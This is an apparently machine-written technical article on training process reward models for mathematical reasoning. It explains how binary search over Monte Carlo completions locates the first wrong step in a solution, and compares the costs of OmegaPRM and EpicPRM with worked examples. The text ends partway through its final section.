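# Labelling the first wrong step in mathematical solutions by binary search, to train process reward models

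## What a step-level verifier needs to be told

A process reward model (PRM), also called a step-level verifier, is a language model that scores each step of a worked solution, most often another language model's solution to a mathematics problem. The older outcome reward model (ORM) gives the whole solution one score, according to how likely the final answer is to be right. People use both kinds of model to choose the highest-scoring of N sampled solutions to a problem (best-of-N), or to provide rewards when they train the model that writes the solutions.

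Both kinds of verifier learn from labelled solutions, but PRM labels are much harder to produce. If a problem has a known answer, a program can produce an ORM label by comparing the solution's final answer with it. A PRM label has to mark which step is wrong, which an answer key doesn't show. People wrote the first large sets of step labels. In late 2023 researchers began to get them from language models, at first by testing every step of a solution and then, from June 2024, by searching for the first wrong step. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) still describes getting reliable step labels without exhaustive human annotation as the central challenge for PRMs.

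### One slip in eight steps

Take a small problem. A rectangle is 3 cm longer than it is wide, and its perimeter is 26 cm. What is its area? The answer is 40 square centimetres. Suppose a language model writes this:

1. Let the width be w.
2. The length is then w + 3.
3. The perimeter is 2(w + w + 3), which is 4w + 6.
4. So 4w + 6 = 26.
5. Subtracting 6 from both sides gives 4w = 18.
6. Dividing by 4 gives w = 4.5.
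7. The length is therefore 7.5.
8. The area is 4.5 × 7.5 = 33.75.

Step 5 holds the only slip (26 − 6 is 20). Everything after it is sound arithmetic on a false number.

For an ORM, the question and the eight steps form one training example, labelled 0 because the final answer is 33.75, not 40. For a PRM, each step up to and including the first wrong one has its own label: 1, 1, 1, 1, 0. In *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024) write the ORM as p = ORM(q, x), where q is the question, x is the whole response and p is the probability that the final answer is correct. Their PRM takes the question, the steps so far and the next step, and returns the probability that the next step is correct.

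An outcome reward model (ORM) gets only a 0 for an incorrect solution, so it needs many examples to learn where solutions tend to go wrong. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2024) calls this a credit-assignment problem and notes that it gets worse on hard problems, because nearly every sampled solution has an error somewhere and one more 0 adds little information.

ORM labels also have a weakness that the rectangle does not show: a solution that reaches the right answer through a wrong step still gets a 1. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had experts check solutions by open-weight models of the time. Among solutions with correct final answers, the experts found a wrong step in 3.5% on GSM8K (grade-school word problems), 18.8% on MATH (high-school competition problems) and 51.8% on Omni-MATH (Olympiad-level problems).

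*Math-Shepherd* (Peiyi Wang, Lei Li and colleagues, 2023) reports ORM and PRM scores on a question about an arithmetic sequence from a Hungarian national exam. The ORM gave 0.84 to a solution with a wrong answer and 0.73 to one with the right answer, so best-of-N with the ORM would have preferred the wrong one. The PRM gave the wrong solution 0.99 for its first step, which names the common difference, 0.53 for the second, which adds up six terms incorrectly, and 0.38 for the last. The example was chosen to make the point, but it shows how step scores can help locate an error.

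Training a verifier on step labels rather than outcome labels made little difference to final answers in one study and a clear improvement in another. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) tested both on GSM8K. When an ORM chose among 96 samples, the final answer was wrong 14.8% of the time, compared with 14.1% for a PRM. The ORM's predictions matched the human step labels more often (85%) than the outcome labels it had trained on (77%), perhaps because recognising a correct step is easier than computing the answer. Lightman's group then used a stronger model, the harder MATH problems and far more human labels. Choosing among 1,860 solutions per problem, their PRM picked a correct one for 78.2% of 500 test problems, compared with 72.4% for the ORM and 69.6% for a majority vote over final answers.

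The two verifiers in that comparison were trained on different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues ran a smaller comparison in which only the labels differed, using their large PRM in place of human labellers. Verifiers trained on step labels did better at every training set size. Lightman and colleagues attribute the earlier near-tie to the small amount of step labelling behind it, which is consistent with their own curves.

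### Why the first error is enough

The PRM labels for the rectangle stopped at step 5. Step 6 is hard to label because its arithmetic is valid (18 / 4 = 4.5), but its result is false, since the rectangle's width is 5. Two careful annotators could give it opposite labels and both defend their choice. Zheng and colleagues give this as their reason for asking only for the earliest error. Once a step has derived x = 2 where x should be 3, later steps may follow every rule of algebra and still depend on the wrong value, so their individual correctness becomes "ambiguous or debatable".

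Later papers often credit this convention to Lightman and colleagues, who adopted it for other reasons. They stopped at the first mistake to keep the comparison with outcome labels clean. Both kinds of label then give the same information about a correct solution, and for a wrong one the step labels add only the location of the first mistake. Labels beyond that point would have given the PRM a further advantage. Stopping there also made the work of human labellers similar for both kinds of label, since without an answer key a person judging a whole solution has to look for its first mistake anyway.

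The ambiguity goes away if the label belongs to a prefix instead of a step. A prefix is the question together with the first t steps of a solution, and it either contains an error or does not. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Weakest Link Tells It All* that any extension of a flawed prefix is also flawed. The eight prefixes of the rectangle solution therefore have the labels 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, and the position of the first error, 5, determines all of them. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) defines the training target as this position, which lies between 1 and T + 1 for a solution of T steps, where T + 1 means that there is no error.

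Methods differ slightly in how they treat the steps after the first error. Uesato and colleagues asked annotators for the first major mistake and then marked all the remaining steps incorrect; *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) drops the remaining steps from the training data. Either way, a person or an automated method has to identify only one position per solution.

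The convention assumes that a solution continues from its error to a wrong answer. Newer reasoning models often backtrack after a mistake, so a correct step can follow a wrong one. *Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2025) tested three published PRMs on solutions that all reached the right answer, some without errors and others with an error that the model later repaired. The best PRM accepted 98% of the error-free solutions and 88% of the repaired ones, while the PRM from Math-Shepherd accepted 79% and 27%. Yang's group labels a step in such solutions as correct again once it repairs the mistake or starts a sound new approach, so the position of the first error no longer determines the label of every step.

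### Paying people to find it

The best-known human labels are in PRM800K, the dataset that Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI released with their study. Labellers read a fine-tuned GPT-4's solutions to MATH problems and marked each step positive, negative or neutral. Neutral steps were valid but made no progress, or were subtly misleading. The labellers could see the correct final answer, which helped them catch their own misunderstandings, but not a reference solution, which might have biased them towards one route.

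In the first phase of the work, labellers rated several alternative next steps at each point and could write their own if all the candidates were bad. This was cumbersome because they spent much of their time supervising long, uninteresting solutions, and the phase supplied only about 5% of the data. In the second phase, they received whole solutions and stopped at the first negative step.

The researchers also chose which solutions to have labelled. In each of ten rounds, they sampled many solutions per problem, ranked them with their current PRM, and sent the highest-scoring ones with wrong answers for labelling. These solutions are informative because the PRM must be mistaken about at least one step in each. They then retrained the PRM. As a result, only 14.2% of the solutions in the dataset end correctly, although 73.1% of the individual steps are correct.

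Before the second phase, each labeller had to complete 30 test questions and agree with the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time. More test questions appeared at random during the work, and the team removed labellers whose quality fell too low. The team collected 1,085,590 step labels on 101,599 solutions. After excluding quality-control items and labels from unfinished tasks, it trained on about 800,000 labels, covering 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

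Lightman's group doesn't report what this labelling cost, but it used a large PRM as a substitute labeller in its smaller experiments because human labels would have been too expensive. Human labelling was also difficult for teams working on a smaller scale. For grade-school problems, Uesato and colleagues accepted only 21 of 91 candidate annotators, then discarded about a fifth of the labels and finished with 1,560 solutions. Zheng and colleagues recruited people with doctoral-level mathematics and still discarded about 30% of the solutions, because no three annotators agreed even after up to five had labelled each one. Step-by-step annotation and review for *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of very difficult open-ended problems, took more than 500 hours.

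Human labels may also become less useful as models change. PRM800K covers the mistakes of one version of GPT-4, and Peiyi Wang and colleagues suspected that it transfers imperfectly to solutions by other models, which make different mistakes and write in a different style. If that is right, each new generation of models needs new labels, and a method that needs only the answer key becomes attractive even if its labels are worse.

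### Letting a language model finish the solution

Cut the rectangle solution after step 4 and give that prefix to a language model, which carries on to a final answer. The model in this role is the completer, and each continuation it writes is a completion (many papers say "rollout"). The success rate of the prefix is the probability that the completer reaches the known answer, here 40, from that point. Nobody can observe this probability directly, so one samples k completions and takes the share that end in 40. That share is the Monte Carlo estimate:

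estimate for prefix t = (completions from prefix t that reach the known answer) / k

Suppose k is 8 and seven completions from step 4 reach the correct answer, 40. The estimated success rate is 7/8, or 0.875. After step 5, the completer starts from 4w = 18. If all eight completions then reach 33.75, the estimate is 0. The drop from 0.875 to 0 suggests that step 5 is the first error, without a human having to read the solution. However, the success rate also depends on the completer. A weak completer can fail from a correct prefix, and a strong one can repair a flawed prefix, so some labels will be wrong.

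Two groups turned this into a labelling method at about the same time. In December 2023, Peiyi Wang and colleagues defined the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer, an idea they took from Monte Carlo tree search, a game-playing technique. They sampled solutions to GSM8K and MATH problems from models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, then had a 7-billion-parameter model write eight completions from every step. They described a hard label, which is 1 if at least one completion reaches the known answer and 0 otherwise, and a soft label, which is the fraction of completions that reach it. They trained on hard labels for about 170,000 GSM8K solutions and 270,000 MATH solutions.

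On MATH, the resulting PRM chose better solutions than one trained on PRM800K, which showed that labels made without human readers could train a useful verifier. The result does not establish that the automatic labels were more accurate. There were also about four times as many of them, and they were for solutions much like the ones under test. Peiyi Wang's group offers these two differences as explanations.

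Zihan Wang, Yunxuan Li and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier*, independently developed nearly the same procedure and called it model-induced process supervision (MiPS). They used Google's PaLM 2 models, had the same model write each solution and complete its prefixes, and trained the verifier on soft labels.

Both methods are forms of per-step labelling. A solution with M steps needs k completions from each step, or k × M in all. The rectangle solution, with eight steps and k = 8, needs 64. In the MiPS experiments, a MATH solution had 11 steps on average and k was 8, which makes 88 completions. A GSM8K solution had only 4.5 steps on average, but k was 32, which makes 144. With eight solutions to each of 8,000 MATH problems, the MATH labels alone required more than five million completions. Longer reasoning takes even more computation. When Yang and colleagues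 labelled nearly a million steps this way, again with eight completions each, they used about 23,040 hours on A100 GPUs, equivalent to more than two and a half years on a single GPU.

Much of that effort goes into finding answers that the first-error convention already implies. If the prefix up to step 4 is sound, so are the three shorter ones, and if the prefix up to step 5 contains an error, so do the three longer ones. Zihan Wang and colleagues, including Liangchen Luo and Yunxuan Li, had suggested saving computation by not testing every step. In June 2024, Luo, Li and others at Google took this further with OmegaPRM, a system that locates the first error by binary search. This cut the number of completions per solution from the order of k × M to the order of k × log M.

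## How binary search finds the first wrong step

Binary search, a standard way of finding a position in an ordered list, can find the first wrong step by repeatedly halving the range of steps that might contain it. In a wrong solution of eight steps, the first test samples completions that continue from step 4. If any of them reaches the known answer, the first four steps are presumably correct and the first error is in steps 5 to 8. If none does, the first error is probably in steps 1 to 4. The next test is in the middle of the remaining half.

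### The procedure

The search needs a question with a known answer, a solution of M steps that ends in a different answer, and a completer, which is a model that finishes partial solutions. The lower bound of the search is a prefix from which at least one completion reached the known answer, and the upper bound is a prefix from which none did. Prefix 0 is the question with no solution steps.

1. Set the lower bound to 0 and the upper bound to M.
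2. If the bounds are adjacent, stop. The step at the upper bound is the first error.
3. Otherwise, take the midpoint, (lower + upper) / 2, rounded down.
4. Sample k completions from the prefix that ends at the midpoint, and compare their final answers with the known answer.
5. If at least one is right, move the lower bound to the midpoint. If none is, move the upper bound there. Return to 2.

Luo and colleagues illustrate the search with an eight-step solution whose first error is at step 7:

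| Test | Bounds before | Prefix tested | Monte Carlo estimate | Bounds after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 and 8 | 4 | 0.25 | 4 and 8 |
| 2 | 4 and 8 | 6 | 0.5 | 6 and 8 |
| 3 | 6 and 8 | 7 | 0 | 6 and 7 |

The estimate rises between step 4 and step 6, which is normal because two more sound steps leave the completer less to do. The rise doesn't affect the search, which only checks whether the estimate is above zero. After three tests the bounds are adjacent, so prefixes 1 to 6 get the label 1, and prefixes 7 and 8 get the label 0. The completer never started from steps 1, 2, 3 or 5, whose labels follow from the successes at steps 4 and 6.

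On the rectangle solution, the search would test steps 4, 6 and 5 and stop at step 5, where 26 − 6 became 18.

Luo's group treats the two possible results of a test differently. A success means that the first half is correct, while a failure means only that the error is "very likely" there. One right completion proves that the completer can reach the answer from that prefix, whereas k wrong ones may be bad luck. (The first inference can fail too, if the completer repairs an error.)

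*Unlocking Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning via Process Reward Model* (2025), which covers problems that include images, gives pseudocode for the same search with slightly different bookkeeping. The team ran it on about 553,000 wrong solutions with 16 completions per test. This took about 20 hours on 16 H100 GPUs, or 320 GPU-hours.

### What the search takes for granted

The search relies on four assumptions:

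- The question has a known answer.
- The full solution ends in a wrong answer.
- Some completion from the bare question reaches the right answer.
- Once a prefix fails, every longer prefix fails too.

A program can decide whether a completion succeeded only if the answer is known. Luo and colleagues note as a limitation that people therefore still have to supply question-and-answer pairs, and that the method would need adapting for open-ended tasks.

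The second and third assumptions supply the two starting bounds. The second is easy to check by comparing answers. The third requires some sampling, and if it goes unchecked, the search can return a wrong label without any visible error. When the completer cannot solve the question, every test fails, the upper bound moves down to 1, and the search returns step 1 even if that step is correct. To reduce this risk, Luo's group made 32 attempts at each training question and dropped the questions with no right answers. It also dropped those with no wrong answers, because a completer that can solve a question very easily may succeed even from a flawed prefix.

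Questions too hard for the completer can be common. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) sorted wrong solutions to hard mathematics problems by where recovery became impossible. The solutions came from two Qwen3 reasoning models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters. A prefix counted as unrecoverable if the estimated success rate was at most 0.1 there and at every later prefix tested. By this standard, more than half of the wrong solutions were unrecoverable from the bare question. The next largest group became unrecoverable partway through, which is the case binary search is designed for.

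The solutions in the smallest group stayed recoverable to the end, even though their final answers were wrong. On such a solution, every test tends to succeed, so the search returns the last step. That label is correct if the model made its first mistake there, but the completer may instead have kept repairing an earlier mistake. If a labelling run places many first errors at step 1 or at the last step, those labels are therefore worth checking.

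### When success comes back

The fourth assumption is not guaranteed, because the search tests only whether a completer succeeds, and a completer could fail at step 3 and succeed at step 4. The assumption would hold by definition if the search tested whether each prefix was correct, because a flawed prefix stays flawed however it continues, as Jia and colleagues note.

The search starts with a lower bound at a prefix that succeeds and an upper bound at one that fails. Each test moves one bound to a prefix with the same result, so the lower bound always succeeds and the upper bound always fails. When the bounds become adjacent, the step between them is one where success dropped to zero. If every prefix after a failing one also fails, there is only one such step, and it is the first error as far as the completer can tell. If a later prefix can succeed, there may be several such steps, and the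 search finds one of them.

Here is a made-up solution of eight steps in which success comes back twice:

| Prefix | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does any completion succeed? | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | no | no | yes | no |

The search tests step 4 (yes), step 6 (no) and step 5 (no), and returns step 5. Testing the prefixes in order and stopping at the first failure would return step 2, while looking for the point after which nothing succeeds would return step 8. There is a drop to zero at each of these three steps, but finding more than one requires testing more prefixes.

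How often the assumption fails depends on the solutions. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (2026) traces the probability of success along solutions to AIME 2024, a high-school competition, for six models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 families. The curves are erratic, rising and dropping very sharply within a few tokens, and some stretches of reasoning make success less likely. Much of this doesn't affect the search, because a swing between 0.2 and 0.9 doesn't change a test result unless all k completions happen to fail. The assumption fails only when the probability, or its estimate, rises again after reaching zero.

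Subhnil's group saw such returns in its long reasoning traces. With few completions per prefix, zero estimates were common, and a clearly positive estimate could follow a zero. The first step with the lowest estimate was rarely the step after which recovery was no longer possible. Part of the disagreement must be sampling noise, because each estimate came from only 4 to 16 completions. Some is also expected when models repair their own mistakes, as they did in the solutions that Yang and colleagues labelled.

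Subhnil and colleagues get round the problem by replacing the success rate at each step with the highest rate at that step or any later one:

V*(t) = the largest success rate among prefixes t, t + 1, …, T

This quantity never rises as t grows, so it crosses any threshold only once. However, computing it requires estimates from prefixes throughout the solution. The researchers tested the question alone, the first two steps and then every second step, which loses most of the savings from binary search.

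Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, objects more broadly that binary-search labelling seems to assume a model either can or cannot solve a problem from a given point, and switches between the two only once. Bulut tested two small models on MATH problems and took 148 cases in which a model had succeeded on one to three of four attempts. After four more attempts, 55 of these cases were still in between, with three to five successes out of eight. The four new attempts, which were not used to choose the cases, again produced one to three successes in 58% of cases.

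This shows that intermediate success rates are real, but the search can still work with them. Once the success rate falls to zero, it must stay at zero for all later steps, but the earlier rates don't have to be close to 1. A prefix with a true success rate of 0.3 still passes a test of eight completions about 94% of the time (1 − 0.7⁸), because only one completion has to be correct. The objection is stronger against a search that uses a higher threshold, such as half of the completions, because success rates can then cross the threshold more than once.

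Another of Bulut's experiments suggests a more practical danger, which is limiting the length of completions too tightly. When Bulut allowed 1,024 tokens of reasoning after each prefix, one of the models, Ministral-3, seemed to go from failure to success partway through some solutions. When Bulut raised the limit to 4,096 tokens, the model solved the same problems from prefixes of just 16 tokens. The short prefixes had failed because the remaining work did not fit within the original limit. In a labelling run, a tight limit would make early prefixes fail and later ones succeed, the reverse of the order that the search assumes.

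### Right answers with a flawed step

Binary search cannot find an error in a solution that still ends in the right answer, because it has no failing step to use as an upper bound. Some completions sampled from the question alone reach the right answer, and so does the full solution, so the success rate need not fall to zero anywhere between them. If some completions from the midpoint also succeed, the result doesn't show which half to search next.

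Sampling more completions would not help binary search find a flawed step in a solution that reached the right answer. The remaining steps of that solution are a successful completion of any of its prefixes. If the same model writes the solution and completes its prefixes, every prefix has a success rate above zero, so with enough completions the rule "correct if any completion succeeds" accepts them all. Per-step labelling could show a dip in the estimated success rate at the flawed step, but under the same rule its hard labels would be no better than binary search's.

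The gap matters most on difficult problems. Zheng and colleagues also found an error in 32.2% of the solutions with correct final answers from OlympiadBench, a set of Olympiad-level problems. Labelling runs often include solutions with correct final answers anyway, because the verifier needs examples without errors. *Unlocking Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning* added about 180,000 of them and marked every step as correct, so any flawed step in them entered the training data with the wrong label.

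### What the search saves

A solution of M steps has M possible positions for the first error, and each test roughly halves the number that remain. The search therefore needs at most log₂ M tests, rounded up. Each test uses k completions, compared with k × M completions in total for labelling every step.

A fairer comparison is with a scan that tests prefixes in order and stops at the first failure. If the first error is at step e, the scan needs e tests. With k = 8, the numbers of completions are:

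| Steps in the solution | Per-step labelling | Scan, error at the halfway step | Binary search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 64 | 32 | 24 |
| 16 | 128 | 64 | 32 |
| 32 | 256 | 128 | 40 |
| 64 | 512 | 256 | 48 |

On short solutions most of the saving comes from stopping early, which a scan also does. The search pulls ahead as solutions get longer. OmegaPRM aims to divide each solution into 16 pieces, which makes about four tests per search, a quarter of the cost of testing every piece. (Luo's group reports a 75-fold gain for the whole system, which must therefore owe much to something other than the binary search.)

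The scan does better still when errors come early, and it needs fewer tests than binary search whenever e is smaller than log₂ M. In an eight-step solution, it needs fewer if the first error is at step 1 or 2, and the same number if it is at step 3. In Zheng's expert-labelled solutions, a large share of first errors fell within the first four steps on GSM8K and MATH, and between the second and sixth steps on the two Olympiad-level sets. The solutions with errors were also short, averaging 5.3 steps on GSM8K, 6.8 on MATH, 8.9 on OlympiadBench and 8.6 on Omni-MATH. For a seven-step MATH solution, binary search needs two or three tests and a scan that finds an error in the first four steps needs one to four, so the two methods differ little. Only 17.8% of the MATH solutions with errors had ten or more steps, compared with 33.9% on OlympiadBench.

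Human readers marked these positions, but a completer may still reach the correct answer when it starts a few steps after the error a human would mark. A scan would then run past the human-marked error.

In the long reasoning traces that Subhnil's group studied, where each step had at least 400 tokens, recovery usually became impossible at a late step. Predicting a late step from the length of the trace alone did at least as well as any single model they trained to find that step from the reasoning model's internal activations. Their definition favours late positions, since it picks the last drop rather than the first. Still, if a trace has 64 steps and the first failure is at step 48, a scan takes 48 tests and a binary search takes six. Binary search therefore saves the most tests on long, self-correcting solutions, but the assumption that failure is permanent is also weakest there.

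### The measured cost, and an adaptive version

Sun, Du and colleagues (2025), in *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model*, measured these costs while building EpicPRM, a labelling system for MATH problems. They located the first error in 800 wrong solutions in three ways: with a scan, with a plain binary search, and with an adaptive search that takes the difficulty of the question into account. Solutions in their dataset averaged about 10 steps. The columns per solution and per test follow from their totals:

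| Method | Prefixes tested | Tests per solution | Completions | Completions per test | Tokens generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scan | 4,204 | 5.3 | 209,810 | 50 | 76.67 million |
| Binary search | 2,620 | 3.3 | 133,780 | 51 | 42.52 million |
| Adaptive search | 2,539 | 3.2 | 70,400 | 28 | 27.30 million |

The 3.3 tests per solution are consistent with the three or four that binary search should need for ten steps. Testing every prefix would have taken roughly 8,000 tests. A scan that stops at the first failure avoids nearly half of them, and binary search avoids about 1,600 more.

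Binary search cut the number of tests by 38% and the number of tokens by 45%. Tokens probably fell further because binary search runs fewer tests from early steps, which require the longest completions. A completion from step 1 contains almost the whole solution, while one from step 8 contains only the ending. A scan always starts with the early steps, but binary search tests them only if previous results suggest an early mistake.

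The scan and the plain search used a fixed 48 completions per test. Both totals are about 8,000 completions higher than that rate would give. The extra completions may come from one additional test of each bare question, shared among several solutions to it. If so, checking the lower bound added only about 6% to the number of completions the binary search used.

The adaptive search changes two things. First, it chooses where to start according to how hard the question is. In 22,000 wrong solutions, Sun and colleagues found that the first error tends to come early when the question is hard for the completers and late when it is easy. They had expected this because people go wrong near the beginning of complex problems and make calculation slips later in simple ones. EpicPRM rates each question from 0 (hardest) to 10 according to how often completions from the bare question succeed. For ratings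 below 2, the first test is a quarter of the solution's length before the midpoint. For ratings of 6 or more, it is the same distance after the midpoint. For ratings in between, and for every later test, the search uses the ordinary midpoint.

The midpoint is the best first test when the error is equally likely to be at any step. When early errors are more likely, a better first test is the earlier step that divides the probability in half. The gain depends on how accurately those probabilities are estimated. Suppose the search on an eight-step solution starts at step 2 instead of step 4. If the error is in the first two steps, the search needs two tests instead of three. If the error is later, six candidates remain after the first test, and the search needs three or four tests in total. When every position is equally likely, the average rises from 3 tests to 3.25.

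With the new starting point, the adaptive version tested only 3% fewer prefixes than the plain search. Sun's group attributes this to the length of the solutions. A search over ten steps usually takes fewer than four tests, so there are few tests to save.

The second change is that EpicPRM varies the number of completions by question. It starts with 16 completions from the question alone and adds more until at least ten have succeeded, up to a maximum of 72 in this comparison. Easy questions need 16 or slightly more, and hard ones get more still, which lowers the risk of missing a rare success.

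Nearly all of the extra saving comes from this second change, sampling fewer completions at each test. At 51 completions per test, the 2,539 adaptive tests would have used about 130,000 completions, only some 4,000 fewer than the plain search. Sampling less saved about 59,000 more. Tokens fell less than completions (36% compared with 47%), perhaps because the completions that EpicPRM skipped were mostly for easy questions with short solutions.

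The saving also depends on the baseline, which uses 48 completions per test, six times as many as Luo's group used. With eight completions per test, a plain binary search would have needed about 21,000 completions for the same 2,620 prefixes, less than a third of the adaptive total. EpicPRM samples more because it compares each prefix's success rate with that of the bare question instead of only checking whether it is zero, and eight completions give too coarse an estimate for that comparison.

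## Setting up a labelling run and reusing its completions

One binary search labels one wrong solution. A labelling run repeats the search over thousands of questions. Setting one up means choosing the questions, the completer, how to cut solutions into steps and how many completions to use per test. OmegaPRM, which Luo and colleagues built at Google, is a useful example of these choices. Unlike the plain search, it keeps the completions from every test and later searches the wrong ones for errors.

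### Four choices before the run

Luo and colleagues took their questions from the same 12,000 MATH training problems as Lightman's group and set 500 aside for testing. After the completer's 32 trial attempts at each question, they kept only the questions it solved in some attempts but not in others.

This filter removes hopeless questions but keeps many on which a single test is unreliable. Suppose the completer solves a question 5% of the time. The question has an 81% chance of getting at least one right answer in 32 attempts, which keeps it in the run. But a test of eight completions from the bare question would find no right answer 66% of the time.

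The completer was a version of Gemini Pro that the researchers had fine-tuned on mathematical instructions. It solved about 51% of the MATH test problems. They also used Gemma 2 27B, an open-weight model, without fine-tuning and with four worked examples in its prompt. A completer's strength affects both the accuracy of the labels and which questions pass the filter. If a model could solve nearly every MATH problem, the filter would remove most of them as too easy, so a stronger completer needs harder questions.

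Earlier datasets cut solutions into steps by rule, usually at line breaks. Luo and colleagues noticed that many of the steps in the Math-Shepherd data were not very coherent units, and suspected that a PRM doesn't need meaningful boundaries. OmegaPRM therefore accepts any run of consecutive tokens as a step. It stops each search when the remaining stretch is shorter than one-sixteenth of the average solution length. If solutions average 400 tokens, a piece has about 25, so an 800-token solution has about 32 pieces and needs one more test than a 400-token solution.

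Such a cut can fall in the middle of an equation. In the rectangle solution, one piece might end with "gives 4w =" and the next begin with the wrong number, 18. The completer can carry on from there without trouble, but the PRM then trains on some steps that start or stop mid-thought. Luo and colleagues support their choice by reporting that the pieces have much the same spread of lengths as steps cut by rule, but this doesn't show whether mid-thought cuts make the PRM worse. That could be tested by training two PRMs on the same solutions, cut in the two different ways.

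OmegaPRM samples eight completions for each test, so an estimate can take only nine values, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.125. That resolution is enough for the search but coarse for soft labels.

### Keeping the completions in a tree

A plain search throws its completions away once it has counted the right answers. Yet each completion, joined to its prefix, is a full solution to the question, and many of them are wrong. OmegaPRM stores them in a tree whose root is the bare question and whose other nodes are longer prefixes. Each node holds:

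- the question and the steps so far;
- all the completions sampled from that prefix;
- the Monte Carlo estimate, written MC;
- N, the number of times the system has picked a completion from this node to search;
- a score, Q, for each completion.

An edge of the tree leads from one prefix to a longer one, and may cover a single step or several.

The rectangle problem shows how the tree grows. Suppose three of eight completions from the bare question reach 40, so MC is 0.375 at the root. One of the five wrong ones is the eight-step solution with the error in step 5. The search tests step 4, where seven of eight completions succeed, then steps 6 and 5, where none do. These three tests locate the error and produce 24 new completions.

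One of these is especially useful: the eighth completion from step 4, which went wrong although the other seven succeeded. It must contain a new mistake after step 4. OmegaPRM can search it next without sampling a new solution, and the lower bound of the search is already set because step 4 is known to succeed. If the completion has four steps, the search needs two tests instead of the three needed for a whole eight-step solution.

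The pool of completions to search includes only those from prefixes with an estimate strictly between 0 and 1. When the estimate is 0, the prefix probably contains an error that the search has already located, and searching its completions would only find that error again. When the estimate is 1, there are no wrong completions to search. In the rectangle example, the pool therefore excludes the 16 completions from steps 5 and 6.

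The system picks a completion from the pool, searches it, adds the new prefixes and completions to the tree, updates the counts and starts again. It stops when the pool is empty or after 100 searches for the question. With 16 pieces and eight completions per test, 100 searches produce at most about 3,200 completions per question.

Reusing completions makes the labelled solutions less varied. Up to 100 of them may share their opening steps, and all of them come from one model, because the completer's solutions are the ones searched next. A run without a tree can label solutions from several models.

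### Which completion to search next

Luo and colleagues wanted to run the binary search on wrong completions from prefixes that usually lead to the right answer. They took the idea from Lightman's group, who had sent convincing wrong solutions to their human labellers. If the completer succeeds from a prefix seven times out of eight, its one failure comes from a mistake it could have avoided, and a PRM that learns to spot such mistakes should be more useful.

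The score for a completion r from a prefix s is

Q(s, r) = α^(1 − MC(s)) × β^(len(r)/L)

where len(r) is the length of the completion in tokens. The constants are α = 0.5, β = 0.9 and L = 500. The first factor rises towards 1 as the success rate of the prefix rises. The second lowers the score of long completions.

Here is the calculation for two wrong completions in the rectangle tree, with made-up lengths:

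| | From the bare question | From step 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo estimate | 0.375 | 0.875 |
| Length in tokens | 200 | 100 |
| 0.5^(1 − MC) | 0.648 | 0.917 |
| 0.9^(len/500) | 0.959 | 0.979 |
| Q | 0.62 | 0.90 |

The completion from step 4 ranks first, mostly because of its prefix. Length matters much less. Each additional 500 tokens reduces the score by 10%, so this completion would have to be about 1,750 tokens longer for the two scores to be equal. The formula doesn't account for whether a completion's answer is correct, so an implementation has to exclude completions with correct answers separately.

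High-scoring completions should also give more reliable labels. If the true success rate is 0.125 and stays the same after a sound next step, eight completions will all fail by chance about 34% of the time. At a rate of 0.875, that almost never happens, so a test with no successes is much stronger evidence of an error.

If Q alone decided, the system might keep returning to a few promising prefixes. OmegaPRM therefore adds an exploration term and picks the completion with the highest sum of the two:

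U(s) = c × √(total visits to all prefixes) / (1 + N(s)), with c = 0.125

After one search, which started from the root, the root has N = 1 and the total is 1. The root therefore gets 0.125 × 1/2 = 0.0625, while step 4, with N = 0, gets 0.125. The sums are 0.68 for the root and 1.02 for step 4, so the completion from step 4 is still next.

Luo and colleagues say that this rule favours rarely visited prefixes at first and gradually shifts towards high values of Q. With their constants, the opposite seems to happen if the total visit count covers the whole tree. After 64 searches, an unvisited prefix gets a bonus of 1.0 and one with a single visit gets 0.5. When k is 8, the success rate can change Q by at most about 0.37, which is less than that gap. Since each search can add unvisited prefixes, late in a run the visit count would often decide which prefix is selected, and Q would mainly rank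 prefixes with equal visit counts.

### Where a 75-fold gain could come from

Luo and colleagues measured OmegaPRM's efficiency by giving it the same computing budget as per-step labelling. Per-step labelling produced 200,000 data points and OmegaPRM produced 15 million, 75 times as many. They trained their PRM on a random sample of 1.5 million of the OmegaPRM data points.

The paper doesn't break this gain down, so we have to infer the explanation from its other numbers. With 16 pieces, binary search reduces the work by a factor of four at most. The remaining factor of about 19 must come from reusing completions and from what the researchers counted as a data point.

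Reuse can explain some of it. Avoiding the need to sample a new solution saves little, because that is only one sample compared with the 32 completions in four tests. Starting from a prefix that already succeeded saves more. If a completion covers only the last four of 16 pieces, two tests are enough to label the full solution, an eightfold saving over testing all 16. However, the tree already contained 12 of those 16 steps, so the eightfold figure counts their labels again.

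The rest probably comes from how data points were counted. If the per-step run also sampled eight completions per test and counted each tested prefix as one data point, its 200,000 data points took 1.6 million completions. With roughly the same number of completions, OmegaPRM would have produced more than nine data points per completion. That is only possible if its count includes many steps that the search never tested, such as the steps of stored completions.

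Alternatively, the two runs may have used different units. If the 200,000 were whole solutions with 16 labelled pieces each, per-step labelling produced 3.2 million labels and the gain is only 4.7-fold, close to what halving alone provides. The published figures are not enough to confirm either explanation. Someone planning a run would be safer assuming a four- to eightfold gain than a 75-fold one.

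### Two versions for problems with images

OmegaPRM labelled solutions to text problems, with a proprietary model as the main completer. Two other teams have released code and data for systems that apply the same binary search to problems with images, but only one of these systems keeps OmegaPRM's tree.

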